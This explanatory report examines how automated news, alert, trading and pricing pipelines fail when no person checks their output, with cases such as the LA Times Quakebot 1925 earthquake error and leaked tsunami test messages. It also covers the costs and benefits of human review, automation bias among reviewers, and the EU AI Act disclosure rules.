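# How news, alert, trading and pricing systems fail when no person checks them before release

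## What a release pipeline is and how errors enter it

A *release pipeline* is a chain of software that takes in data, decides what to do with it, and publishes or acts on the result. Newspapers use them to report earthquakes, public agencies to warn people by phone, trading firms to place orders on an exchange, and online shops to set prices. The *release* is the moment an output reaches the public, a market or another organisation's system. In many pipelines no person approves the output before release, usually because it is most useful in the first few minutes or because there is too much of it to read. For example, the Sacramento Bee's earthquake and wildfire bots were producing dozens of posts a day in March 2026, according to SFist's *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work* (2026).

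Quakebot is a program that has written short earthquake stories for the Los Angeles Times since about 2012. On 21 June 2017, the Times used it to report a 1925 magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara as if it had just happened.

### The parts of a pipeline

A pipeline starts from a source. Quakebot's source is the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors earthquakes, which emails a notice of each new one to anyone who subscribes. These emails are *upstream data*, which is data a pipeline receives from a source that it does not control or did not check. CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* pointed out that the emails carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them. USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, a public list of its serious mistakes, explains that most reports of US earthquakes go out automatically if they meet certain quality standards,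 that faster reports are more often wrong, and that stricter standards have in practice held back reports of real earthquakes.

The next stage is intake, where software converts the incoming data into a form the later stages can use. Quakebot read the magnitude, place, depth and time from labelled lines in the email. It also stored each earthquake in a database so that it could match the earthquake to later emails revising or withdrawing the report.

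The decision rule determines whether the system releases anything. Ken Schwencke, the Times programmer who built Quakebot, gave an early version four tests of magnitude and location: 2.5 or more in Los Angeles County, 3.0 in California, 4.5 in the United States, and 6.0 anywhere in the world. None of the tests checked the date. An *AI agent* is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. In an agent, the model makes many of the decisions that fixed tests make in Quakebot.

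Then there is the output itself. Quakebot filled in a prewritten template and put the result into the newspaper's publishing system.

The *downstream users* come last. They are the people or systems that act on what the pipeline released. The Times was a downstream user of the Survey, and the Times's readers were downstream users of both. One organisation's release becomes the next user's upstream data, and that user may be a machine. In August 2016 Japan's meteorological agency sent a false alert of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake near Tokyo and cancelled it within seconds. By then at least one smartphone app had passed it on, and some train services were disrupted, according to the Anchorage Daily News, in *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday* (2017). The seismologist John Vidale, quoted in Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California*, thought the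 Santa Barbara error drew more attention than earlier ones partly because "we are starting to implement systems that act automatically."

### The 1925 earthquake of 21 June 2017

A seismologist at the University of California at Santa Barbara had told the Survey that its database put the 1925 earthquake in the wrong place. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) entered a corrected location, and Caltech's Egill Hauksson said they entered it properly. The error entered at the next step, when the software that turns database changes into emails treated the revision as a new earthquake and changed the year from 1925 to 2025.

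According to Route Fifty, Hauksson blamed Unix time, which stores dates as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and said that 1925 "wrapped around" to become 2025. That explanation looks incomplete, because the date moves by about 136 years when a 32-bit Unix clock wraps around. This date moved by exactly 100 years and kept its day and month, as one would expect from software that stores only the last two digits of a year and then guesses the century. The Survey said only that the email software misinterpreted the date.

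The Survey says the email went out at 4:49 p.m. Pacific time. It seems to have reached inboxes at about 4:51, since the Anchorage Daily News reported that the Times published its story and a tweet at 4:52, a minute after the alert. The Times's log of changes to the story, reproduced by iMediaEthics, marks the report as erroneous at 4:55. On those figures, the *time to detection*, the time between a faulty release and its operator learning of the fault, was three minutes at most. An early Associated Press account, carried in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017), says the Times retracted the story after 20 minutes. The two sources may describe different acts, a note on the story and a fuller retraction, but it is unclear from the record whether they do.

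The Survey announced the mistake on Twitter soon after the alert and posted an explanation there at about 5:30, according to KEYT, a Santa Barbara broadcaster. It did not email a correction until about an hour after the first email. Until then, people could find the correction on Twitter, but a program that read only the emails would have kept treating the earthquake as real.

There were signs from the start that the alert was false. The email gave the date as 29 June 2025, eight years in the future, so few news organisations acted on it, according to the BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded* (2017). The Survey's website never listed a new earthquake, and the link in the alert led to a page that gave the year as 1925, according to ABC7's *A 6.8 quake in Santa Barbara*. Nobody on Twitter reported feeling anything, although millions of people would have felt an earthquake of that size,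 and posts about an earthquake usually appear before the official alert.

Software could have caught the first two of these. A *plausibility check* is an automatic test of whether a value could be true, given its date, range, units and other known facts. Here it would only have had to compare the date in the email with the current date. Such a test also guards against *stale data*, which is data that was once true and that a system treats as new. The stale data in this email was unusually hard to detect because the faulty software had replaced the old year with a future one, so a rule that rejected only old dates would have let the email through.

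Counting reports would not have helped either. Dozens of automated tweets repeated the alert within minutes, and a program that treated them as confirmation would have counted the same email dozens of times. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate sources wrong at once.

### Whether an editor saw the story

A Times spokesperson told iMediaEthics that "an editor reviews each Quakebot before it is published." People usually say that Quakebot published the story with nobody watching, and the paper's first statements had encouraged that reading. In them, the Times said it had deleted "an automated tweet" and that Quakebot "automatically writes stories" from Survey alerts.

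These statements can all be true, because writing a story automatically is different from publishing it automatically, and the tweet may have gone out by a separate route. But earlier descriptions of the system disagree. In March 2014 Quakebot's posts entered the publishing system as drafts, and Schwencke checked one for errors before publishing it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday's quake* (2014). *Robot reporters*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, describes an earlier post as one that Schwencke's code both wrote and published, eight minutes after a magnitude 3.2 earthquake and quite possibly while Schwencke slept.

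The timing in 2017 casts some doubt on the spokesperson's version but doesn't rule it out. If the email arrived at 4:51 and the story was live at 4:52, any review took less than about two minutes. The editor may also have had too little information to catch the error. The template in Schwencke's early version gave a weekday and a time of day, but no year. If the Times was still using something like it, an editor who read only the draft would not have seen "2025". So the best-known case of release without a human check may have included a human check that failed. There is better evidence than this one case on how often reviewers catch such errors. Whether or not an editor reviewed it, the story relied on a single source, as the spokesperson acknowledged. Slate (2014) had already reported that Quakebot sometimes wrote up false alerts and did not double-check its facts.

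Afterwards, the Survey promised on its errata page to modify its email software, and Robert de Groot, who works on the agency's earthquake early warning programme, told iMediaEthics that a fix was in place. He said new steps, including a "human element", would keep automatic alerts from running until a person had confirmed them. That cannot apply to every alert, because the Survey still posts most US earthquakes automatically. It probably covers revisions to old records, though the Survey has not said so explicitly. Human involvement does not rule out false alerts. In March 2020 an analyst saving data for a quality review accidentally released a false report of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake near Anderson, California.

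### Four places where an error can arise

How to classify the 2017 error depends on whose pipeline is being investigated. The Survey's database held a correct record of the 1925 earthquake, but its email software misread the record and reported the earthquake as if it had just happened. Quakebot then copied the email accurately. The error was therefore in the source for the Times's pipeline, but in the processing for the Survey's. Anyone investigating a faulty release has to specify the pipeline before saying where the error arose, and each operator can repair only its own part.

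In the simplest case, the source is wrong. In February 2011 broken equipment for relaying seismic data produced a large number of false earthquakes around Yellowstone over about two days. An analyst dismissed one of them, a magnitude 4.6, within four minutes of its broadcast. Faulty data from a station in Nevada led to a false phone warning in December 2025. A scientist quoted on a page from the Office of Congressman Kevin Mullin said the system should have discarded that data. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Survey's automatic detection system reported several earthquakes of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8 in Northern California that never took place. The Sacramento Bee's bot wrote stories about them. The Survey soon took its notices down, but the newspaper's stories were still online days later, linking to pages that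 no longer existed. It seems the Bee's pipeline could pick up new earthquake notices but had no working way to detect that one had been withdrawn.

In other cases the source is right and the pipeline misreads it. On 29 May 2015 instruments in Northern California correctly recorded waves from a magnitude 6.7 earthquake off Alaska, but the software located a magnitude 5.1 near Lewiston, California, because it treated sharp waves as a sign of a nearby earthquake. It made the same mistake the next day with a deeper and larger earthquake off Japan. The Sacramento Bee's wildfire bot appears to have made a cruder misreading in March 2026, when it reported a nonexistent fire in Ventura County, California, just after a 500-acre fire had broken out in Valencia County, New Mexico. The Bee's correction attributed the error to a "system error from data provided by" the National Interagency Fire Center.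 That wording leaves open whether the centre's data had the wrong county or the Bee's software did, and each fault would need a different repair.

An error can also start in the system's own code, even when the data is good and correctly understood. A seismologist on duty quickly deleted the false California earthquakes of May 2015, but a fault in the distribution software kept the deletion notices from reaching email subscribers. After a real magnitude 3.5 earthquake at San Leandro in August 2011, an analyst accidentally deleted the record, which sent subscribers a message withdrawing the report. Staff restored the web page about forty minutes later, but the email software sent no correction because it had a rule against sending updates unless the magnitude had changed significantly. The rule was a sensible way to spare people repeat messages, but whoever wrote it had apparently not considered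 that the previous message might have been a false withdrawal.

Finally, an output can be what its makers intended and still go to the wrong place or at the wrong time. In February 2015, an error during a test at a tsunami warning centre put a report of a magnitude 6.0 earthquake in Puerto Rico on the Survey's public website for about ten minutes. On 19 October 2023, the earthquake app MyShake sent its users a drill alert set for 10:19 a.m. The delivery system read the time as Coordinated Universal Time, so phones in California sounded at 3:19 a.m. About 2.8 million people received the alert, according to ABC10's *Why did the California earthquake test alert go out early*. A *staged release*, which sends an output to a small part of the audience first and continues only if nothing goes wrong, would have woken far fewer people.

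Documents can also be released too early. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official fiscal forecaster, acknowledged in its *Investigation into November 2025 EFO publication error* (2025) that it had made its forecast accessible too early on Budget day that November. According to the BBC (2025), people could guess the file's web address because it followed the pattern of earlier ones, and the file was removed 33 minutes after someone first accessed it successfully.

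The error in the Kenneth Fire warning entered after people had written and approved the message, so their approval could not catch it. On 9 January 2025, staff at Los Angeles County's emergency centre correctly targeted the evacuation warning at the area around the fire, but at 3:56 p.m. it went to the whole county, nearly 10 million people. The outline of the target area had failed to reach the federal system that passes alerts to phones, and the county's software, made by Genasys, did not show that it was missing, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025). Genasys suspected a network disruption. In a letter to Garcia, Los Angeles County (2025) wrote that the company had traced the problem to one version of its user interface and could not reproduce it.

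The county cancelled the warning in 2 minutes 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later. From the next day until 30 January, it had the state send its phone alerts through different software. This amounted to an improvised *stop control*, a way to halt a system's releases immediately, triggered by a person or by the system itself. Genasys added a prompt that warns the sender when a message is about to go county-wide. The prompt is a mild form of *output limit*, a cap that software enforces just before release on the number, size, price or audience of what a system may send. Whether the prompt would catch a repeat depends on which point in the pipeline it checks. If it checks the area the sender has drawn, and the outline is then lost on its way to the federal system, the sender will see no warning and the whole county will get the message again.

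## Deciding which releases may go out without a person

A reviewer who checks each item before release delays it and costs money, but stops some of the errors. Whether that is a good trade depends on a few quantities that an operator can at least estimate. Suppose an item has a chance *p* of being wrong, and a false release would cause a loss *L*. Releasing it at once carries an expected loss of *p* × *L*. If a reviewer looks first and catches a share *r* of the errors, the expected loss drops to *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, but the operator has paid for the review and the item has lost value while it waited. Immediate release is therefore the better choice when

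value lost by waiting + cost of review > *p* × *r* × *L*

The right-hand side is the average loss the review would prevent. A reviewer who catches half the errors prevents half as much loss as one who catches them all, even if the written procedure looks thorough.

### Three worked examples

The figures in this table are invented, and only their rough sizes matter.

| | Earthquake warning | Earnings story | Bankruptcy headline |
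|---|---|---|---|
| Value lost by waiting | $4.9 million | $20 | $5,000 |
| Cost of review | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Chance the item is wrong (*p*) | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of errors caught (*r*) | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Loss from a false release (*L*) | $2 million | $2,000 | $50 million |
| *p* × *r* × *L* | $36,000 | $14 | $40,000 |
| Better choice | Release | Release | Review |
| Value of *p* at which the choice changes | about 74% | about 2.1% | about 1 in 8,000 |

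An earthquake warning reaches people a few seconds before the shaking does, so a review lasting even one minute destroys its whole value. If a true warning is worth $5 million, the operator should release without review unless about three warnings in four are false. (In practice people would stop heeding the warnings long before that, which the example leaves out.)

The decision is much closer for the earnings story. An operator should publish its stories unreviewed if 1% of them are wrong but not if 3% are, and few operators know their error rate precisely enough to tell which applies.

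Whether the bankruptcy headline should go out without review depends on whose losses are counted. A false report can make shareholders sell at a bad price within minutes, and they bear most of the $50 million loss. If the publisher counts only the $1 million it might lose itself in settlements and subscriptions, *p* × *r* × *L* falls to $800 and immediate release looks right. Operators who make this calculation on their own will therefore tend to release too much without review.

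Review can also be partial. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, makes a similar comparison in minutes. An AI model checked AI-written briefs against company accounts, with each figure it looked up counted as 3 minutes and each error it missed as 10 hours. Looking up all nine figures takes 27 minutes and catches every error, so it saves time overall when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error (27 divided by 600). With a single lookup, the model still caught 32% of the planted errors, because it picked the faulty line about twice as often as chance would. One lookup therefore saves time overall when the error rate is above about 1.6%. This isn't direct evidence about human reviewers, but the same arithmetic applies to them, and a ten-second look at the field most likely to be wrong can be worthwhile even when a full review isn't.

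### How many errors a reviewer catches

Of these quantities, *r* is the hardest to guess. People who review a machine's output are prone to *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable for the result, so there is no standard value for *r*.

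How well reviewers catch errors depends partly on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment fairly close to a reviewer's job in a release pipeline. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of company greenhouse gas emissions, each with a value that the researchers had written but attributed to an AI, and asked whether the value was correct. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a planted error. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules about which emissions counted, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

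With *r* at 31% instead of 70%, reviewing the earnings story is worthwhile only if more than about 4.8% of stories are wrong. These workers had the source table in front of them, but the editor who may have approved Quakebot's story about the 1925 earthquake possibly had a draft that didn't include the year.

Workers don't seem to have missed errors for lack of effort. Beck and colleagues offered half of them a bonus for finishing in the top tenth, and it made no meaningful difference, though at £0.75 it may have been too small. Workers spent about as long on wrong values as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds). The researchers also required some workers to supply the correct value whenever they rejected one. Those workers rejected fewer values, both wrong and right, and were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%). So a form that makes rejection laborious will let more errors through,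 even if the accuracy figure looks fine. That makes it a poor choice for checking bankruptcy headlines, where a missed error does far more harm than a needless delay.

There is some evidence that professionals are less prone to automation bias than online workers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's crowdwork platform for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing something like their real job found a much weaker effect or none.

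But an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as the clearest experimental estimate, found that radiologists were far less accurate when an AI suggestion was wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so they coped much better with wrong suggestions but still misjudged more than half of those mammograms.

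Whether people answer before or after seeing the machine's answer may explain part of the spread. In two studies from 2026, people answered first and were much harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That figure understates the problem somewhat, since the 560 include cases in which the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other.

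The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion. Still, an editor who opens a finished story, like the radiologists, already has the machine's answer on the screen. An operator could change that with little effort by asking the reviewer to read the source and enter the date, the place and the main figure before the draft appears.

Both West Point cadets and the public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The formula leaves out the value lost when a reviewer makes the same kind of error by holding back true stories. That loss belongs on the left-hand side, with the loss from waiting.

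### Whether review becomes a formality

All these experiments contained far more errors than a working pipeline would, with errors in 30% of the later mammograms and more than half of the scored emissions tables. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have very serious consequences, points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. As a system gets more accurate, *r* therefore falls along with *p*. The paper also cites Bastani and Cachon, who show that supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as the AI improves. If that is right, the reviewers of a very good pipeline will catch a smaller share of its errors than the percentages above suggest. None of the experiments described here measured how much smaller.

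Workload also matters. If a pipeline produces 200 stories a day, checking them at three minutes each would take an editor ten hours. An editor with eight hours will either fall behind or start skimming. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described skimming, and checked AI output less when they were in a hurry or thought little was at stake. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Some chose to check less, but others noticed only later that they had.

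*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) reports that journalists, some of them professionals, filmed AI-written scripts without fixing phrases that the AI had obviously made up. Better displays may not solve this problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), reviewers of AI agents found errors faster and felt more confident with a clearer display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

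Review is still worthwhile where *L* is large. In the bankruptcy example, a reviewer who catches only one error in ten prevents about $5,000 of expected loss per headline, which is roughly what the delay costs, so review is worth the delay if the reviewer catches more than that. A reviewer can also use information that the pipeline lacks, for instance that the airline in the headline went through bankruptcy years ago and came out of it. In the earnings example, by contrast, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $20 of expected loss at a cost of $30.

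An organization could have people review a few dangerous kinds of item and release routine ones automatically. A newsroom, for example, might publish ordinary earnings stories automatically but hold any draft that mentions bankruptcy, fraud or a death. The reviewer would then see a handful of drafts a day and know why each was held. But software also decides which drafts to hold, and it will miss some that a person should check.

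A person can still check a release straight after it goes out if there is no time to review it first. *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (Fox 5 DC, 2025) reports that the USGS has staff on watch around the clock, and that they checked the data behind a false earthquake warning after it went out in December 2025. Such a check reduces *L*, although it cannot prevent the false release.

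### How much a clean record proves

Operators often argue that a system may run unattended because it has never made a mistake. The strength of this evidence depends on how many releases the system has made. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of *n* consecutive releases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 100 releases without an error, a 3% error rate is compatible with the record.

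ShakeAlert, the USGS system that warns people on the US West Coast of coming shaking, sent a false warning in December 2025. The MyShake app, which passes on its alerts, said afterward that "more than 170 real alerts" had gone out since 2019, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that Angie Lux, a scientist on the project, called the warning the system's first mistaken alert since October 2019. The exact count is uncertain, but 170 is close enough to estimate an upper bound on the false-alert rate. Just before the failure, that bound was 3/170, or about 1.8%. Six years without a false alert were therefore consistent with one alert in 57 being false.

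The incident was "unprecedented", as MyShake said, but a single event is weak evidence that such errors are also "rare". One false alert in 171 is a rate of about 0.6%, and a system with exactly that rate would have more than a one-in-three chance of issuing its first 170 alerts without a false one. With one error, the 95% upper bound on the rate rises to about 2.8%.

On the made-up figures above, a warning system could tolerate a far higher error rate, so none of this means that ShakeAlert should have waited for a person. For the bankruptcy headline, a publisher would need to show that fewer than one in 8,000 is wrong. That would take about 24,000 headlines without an error, or more than six years at ten a day. For the earnings story, 140 stories without an error would be enough.

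The bound is also optimistic. It assumes that someone notices every error. If people notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and nobody may ever notice a wrong figure in an earnings story that few people read. It assumes that the system stays the same, so a new data source or a rewritten module should set *n* back towards zero. And it assumes that future conditions resemble past ones, but the December failure came from several faulty station readings at once, and USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) reports that ShakeAlert's safeguards "proved insufficient" against that combination.

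False alerts of this sort happen when there is no earthquake, so it is slightly odd to divide them by the number of real earthquakes. If we divide by time instead, about six years without a false alert gives an upper bound of one every two years. That is probably the more useful number for a public agency deciding how often it might wake people for nothing.

### Trial runs and deliberate faults

An operator can build up *n* without risking *L* by running the pipeline on live data but not releasing the output. The software processes each item as usual and writes the finished output to a log. Someone then compares the log with what turned out to be true, or with what the staff published by hand in the same period. In the earnings example, 140 correct stories in the log would justify going live, and the software could produce that many within days during a busy results season.

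A trial run covers only the conditions that arise during it, so a run in a quiet month won't test how the system handles withdrawn alerts or corrupted dates. It also leaves the last step untested. Los Angeles County lost the outline of its evacuation area between its own software and the federal system, and a trial run that stopped at the county's software would have recorded a correct warning.

The tester can deal with the first limit by feeding the pipeline items known to be wrong and checking whether it holds them back. The incidents in the previous section supply a starting set: an earthquake notice dated eight years in the future, a notice followed by its own withdrawal, an alert with no target area, and a drill time with no time zone. These tests show whether a known fault would get through again, but they don't estimate *p*, because live operation will produce faults the tester didn't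 choose. They also need strict separation from the live system. In 2015, an error during a test put a nonexistent Puerto Rico earthquake on the Survey's website.

The same method can measure human reviewers. Beck and colleagues knew what share of errors their workers caught because they had planted the errors, and an operator can do the same by adding a few false items to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they stop. About 60 planted errors are enough to measure an *r* of around 80% to within ten percentage points. If a reviewer approves a planted item, the software must remove it before it reaches the public. Spreading the 60 over months is better than using them all in a week, because reviewers who often see errors will look harder than usual and the measured *r* will be too high.

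Without a test like this, an operator's only evidence is the reviewers' approval rate. A 99% approval rate may mean that the pipeline is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading.

### Where the EU AI Act and a union contract draw the line

The European Union's AI Act requires publishers to disclose some AI-written text if they release it without human review, but does not forbid its release. Under Article 50(4), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, anyone who professionally uses an AI system to generate or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15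 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) adopted that July describe review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least fact-checking. A spell-check, a review by another AI system, or approval by an editor who has not engaged with the content does not qualify. The exemption is lost if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off.

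In one of the Commission's examples, a weather institute that posts an AI-written storm warning on social media must label it unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. In another, a civil protection agency need not label an AI-written safety warning that an official approved before release. The rule covers only AI systems, so it probably doesn't apply to a program like Quakebot, which fills in a fixed template.

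In terms of the formula, the Act makes unreviewed release less attractive by whatever trust readers lose when they see a label, and leaves the choice to the publisher. It sets no minimum for *r*, so the publisher could lawfully leave off the label even if an editor checked the story's facts conscientiously but missed the kind of error that two thirds of Beck's workers missed.

A union contract at the American news organisation Politico required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering and 60 days' notice before management introduced tools that would materially affect jobs. On 26 November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract with two products. One, Live Summaries, posted AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate prominently on the homepage. *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), by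 PEN Guild, the union that won the case, reports that no person edited the summaries, that they ran outside the normal content system, and that Politico did not correct their factual errors. The other product wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, also without editorial review and with what the arbitrator called "glaring errors". Ponsford's trade press report, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (2025), also drew on the union's account.

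The arbitrator accepted that AI is better if speed is the goal, but held that on accuracy and accountability it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". He or she was judging tools from 2024, as used "in these instances", and newer models may well write better summaries. But Politico would still have broken the terms on notice and oversight if it had launched a more accurate tool the same way. In 2026 the company agreed to shut down the report writer and not to revive the summaries, according to PEN Guild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

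## Checking incoming data before acting on it

A pipeline that releases items without human review can still check each one first. Five checks are useful: whether the item is new, whether it is a test, whether its units and definitions are the usual ones, whether its value is possible, and whether it fits what the operator already knows. They should run in that order because later checks depend on earlier ones. For example, a limit on earnings per share is of little use if the company has just changed what a share represents.

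The first four checks use only the message and stored tables, so they take milliseconds. The last check often needs information from elsewhere, which can take minutes to arrive. When an item fails, the software can reject it or hold it for a person. Either way, it should notify the operator, because otherwise a feed whose format has changed will look as if it has no new items.

### New items and repeats

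The software checks that an item is new by comparing its date with the current time and its identifier with those of earlier items. An earthquake notice, for example, might have to be less than 30 minutes old and dated no more than a minute in the future. The second limit would have stopped the alert that dated the 1925 earthquake to 2025. An item with no date should also fail the check, because in 2008 investors mistook an old, undated article about United Airlines' bankruptcy for news.

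This check rejects true items that arrive late. After a two-hour outage, a feed may deliver everything it missed at once, and the rule above would discard most of it. That is right for an earthquake warning, because the shaking is over. But an earnings story is still worth publishing two hours late, so the software should accept one that is up to about a day old. The software also has to let withdrawals through, even though a withdrawal normally has the same identifier as the report it withdraws and so looks like a duplicate.

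### Test messages

At about 8:30 a.m. Eastern time on 6 February 2018, the National Tsunami Warning Center, part of the US National Weather Service, sent a routine test. AccuWeather, a private forecasting company, sent it to phones as a real tsunami warning. The Weather Service said "at least one private sector company" had released the test as official, according to Fortune's *New York City Is Warned of an Impending Tsunami* (2018).

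In a statement around midday, AccuWeather (2018) blamed the Weather Service, saying that the header contained the word "TEST" but the codes that computers read were those of a real warning. By the evening, AccuWeather (2018) was saying that the codes contradicted each other. One element indicated a real warning and another a possible test, and the company's system had defaulted to the real warning because people might have only minutes to escape. A program that read only the codes could not have recognised the test if the first account is right, but under the second it had evidence of a test and AccuWeather's own rule overrode it.

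Sources disagree on how long the official correction took. The Texas Tribune's *National Weather Service, AccuWeather trade blame for false tsunami warning* (2018) reports 30 minutes, while NPR (2018) says the National Weather Service tweeted about the incident more than an hour after the false warning. AccuWeather believed that a corrected message, sent in a non-standard format, had triggered more false warnings at other companies.

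In May 2018 another tsunami test reached the public, this time through Alaska's Emergency Alert System, which broadcasts on television and radio. Daryl Herzmann, a systems analyst at Iowa State University, said in AccuWeather's *Miscoded test Tsunami Warning wrongly distributed in Alaska and causes public concern* (2018) that the test went out twice. The first copy broke off about halfway, before the code that marked it as a test. The Weather Service blamed a vendor for decoding the message improperly and, according to CBS News' *'There Is NO Tsunami Warning'*, also said that a retransmission had shortened a correctly coded message. Czarnecki's *False tsunami alarm* (2018) forwards a mailing-list post in which Rob Dale claims instead that the Weather Service cut the message off itself and often does, but the post is weak evidence for this.

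Whoever shortened the message, the receiving software treated it as a real warning because it had no test mark. A safer rule is to release a message only if it is complete and carries a code for "live". Weather Service messages end with a fixed marker, so software can tell when the end is missing. The drawback is that a real warning that arrives damaged is held until a full copy arrives.

The National Weather Service changed its message coding from 1 April 2019. Under its *Changes to Valid Time Event Codes (VTEC) and Event Tracking Numbers (ETN)* (2018), the code in a test starts with /T instead of the /O used in live messages, and the test's event number starts with 9. The agency also moved the code near the top of the message, to match its other alerts. AccuWeather had complained about the format since 2014, and the move lends it some support, because a program written for the other alerts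 would have looked for the code in the wrong place.

Tests have still reached the public since then. On 17 February 2026, the alert system of Cape May County, New Jersey, forwarded residents a message headed "TSUNAMI TEST MESSAGE", which the Weather Service's local office had sent to the tsunami centre (WPG Talk Radio, 2026). The 2019 change covered the centre's own tests, and it is unclear whether messages sent to the centre carry the code. By June, the National Weather Service (2026) was stating in its test notices that third-party apps should not pass the tests on to the public.

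On 3 July 2017 the US stock market closed at 1 p.m., three hours early, for Independence Day. That evening websites and trading screens showed wildly wrong prices for Nasdaq-listed shares. Amazon seemed to have lost more than half its value, and more than a dozen securities were listed at exactly $123.47. A Nasdaq spokesman said in Bloomberg's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017) that data providers, including Bloomberg's parent company, had "improperly disseminated test data" that goes out every day. Nasdaq's price feed had no mark identifying the prices as test data. Google said it had received the prices from a partner, which had received them from Nasdaq. No trades took place at the false prices.

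The early close probably explains why a daily test caused trouble that day. The feed normally stops transmitting at 8:01 p.m. but stops at 5:01 p.m. after an early close, according to UTP Plan's *UTP SIP Transmission Schedule*. ZDNet reported that Nasdaq told receivers to delete everything that had arrived after 5:16 p.m. Software that accepted prices until 8 p.m. every day would have taken in almost three hours of test data. Fortune (2017) reported that the false prices appeared at around 6:30 p.m., which is consistent with this explanation.

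The timetable warns customers that "unmarked test data" may go out on the live channels outside market hours, and makes them responsible for protecting their own databases. Customers of this feed therefore have to filter out test data using a calendar of market hours, which someone has to keep current. UTP Plan's *SIP Extended Trading Hours Implementation* (2026) sets 6 December 2026, subject to regulatory approval, as the start of trading sessions that run from 9 p.m. to 8 p.m. the next day. After that change, a rule that discards everything after 8 p.m. will discard real prices from 9 p.m. onward.

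Test data keeps getting out partly because testing the whole delivery path requires sending test messages over the live channel. The Weather Service wants to know whether a warning would reach its recipients, and a message on a separate channel can't show that. Nasdaq's feed has had separate channels for its weeknight tests since November 2017, which protects receivers, but those messages don't test the live channel. On a shared channel, receivers have to read the mark that identifies a message as a test, and the sender cannot make them do so. The Weather Service says hundreds of vendors redistribute its messages. If 300 vendors each misread one test in 10,000, twelve tests a year would give the public a false warning about every three years.

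Separate test systems can fail too. In 2011 the trading firm Knight Capital quoted prices from leftover test data. In October 2026 a system update exposed an Oregon election test site to search engines, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon election test data accidentally exposed to public internet, search engines*.

### Units and definitions

On 15 July 2015 the Associated Press (AP) published an automated story headlined "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts", although Netflix had beaten them. Netflix had also split its stock, turning each old share into seven new ones, and trading at the new price began that day. The story compared a profit of 6 cents per new share with a forecast of 32 cents. According to Fusion's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*, that forecast was probably per old share. This would make it about 4.6 cents per new share.

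Business Insider's *Humans* pointed out that the story also said Netflix shares "have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year". This figure reflects the same mistake. A 71% fall leaves each share at 29% of its earlier price, and seven such shares are worth 203% of that price, so an investor's holding had roughly doubled.

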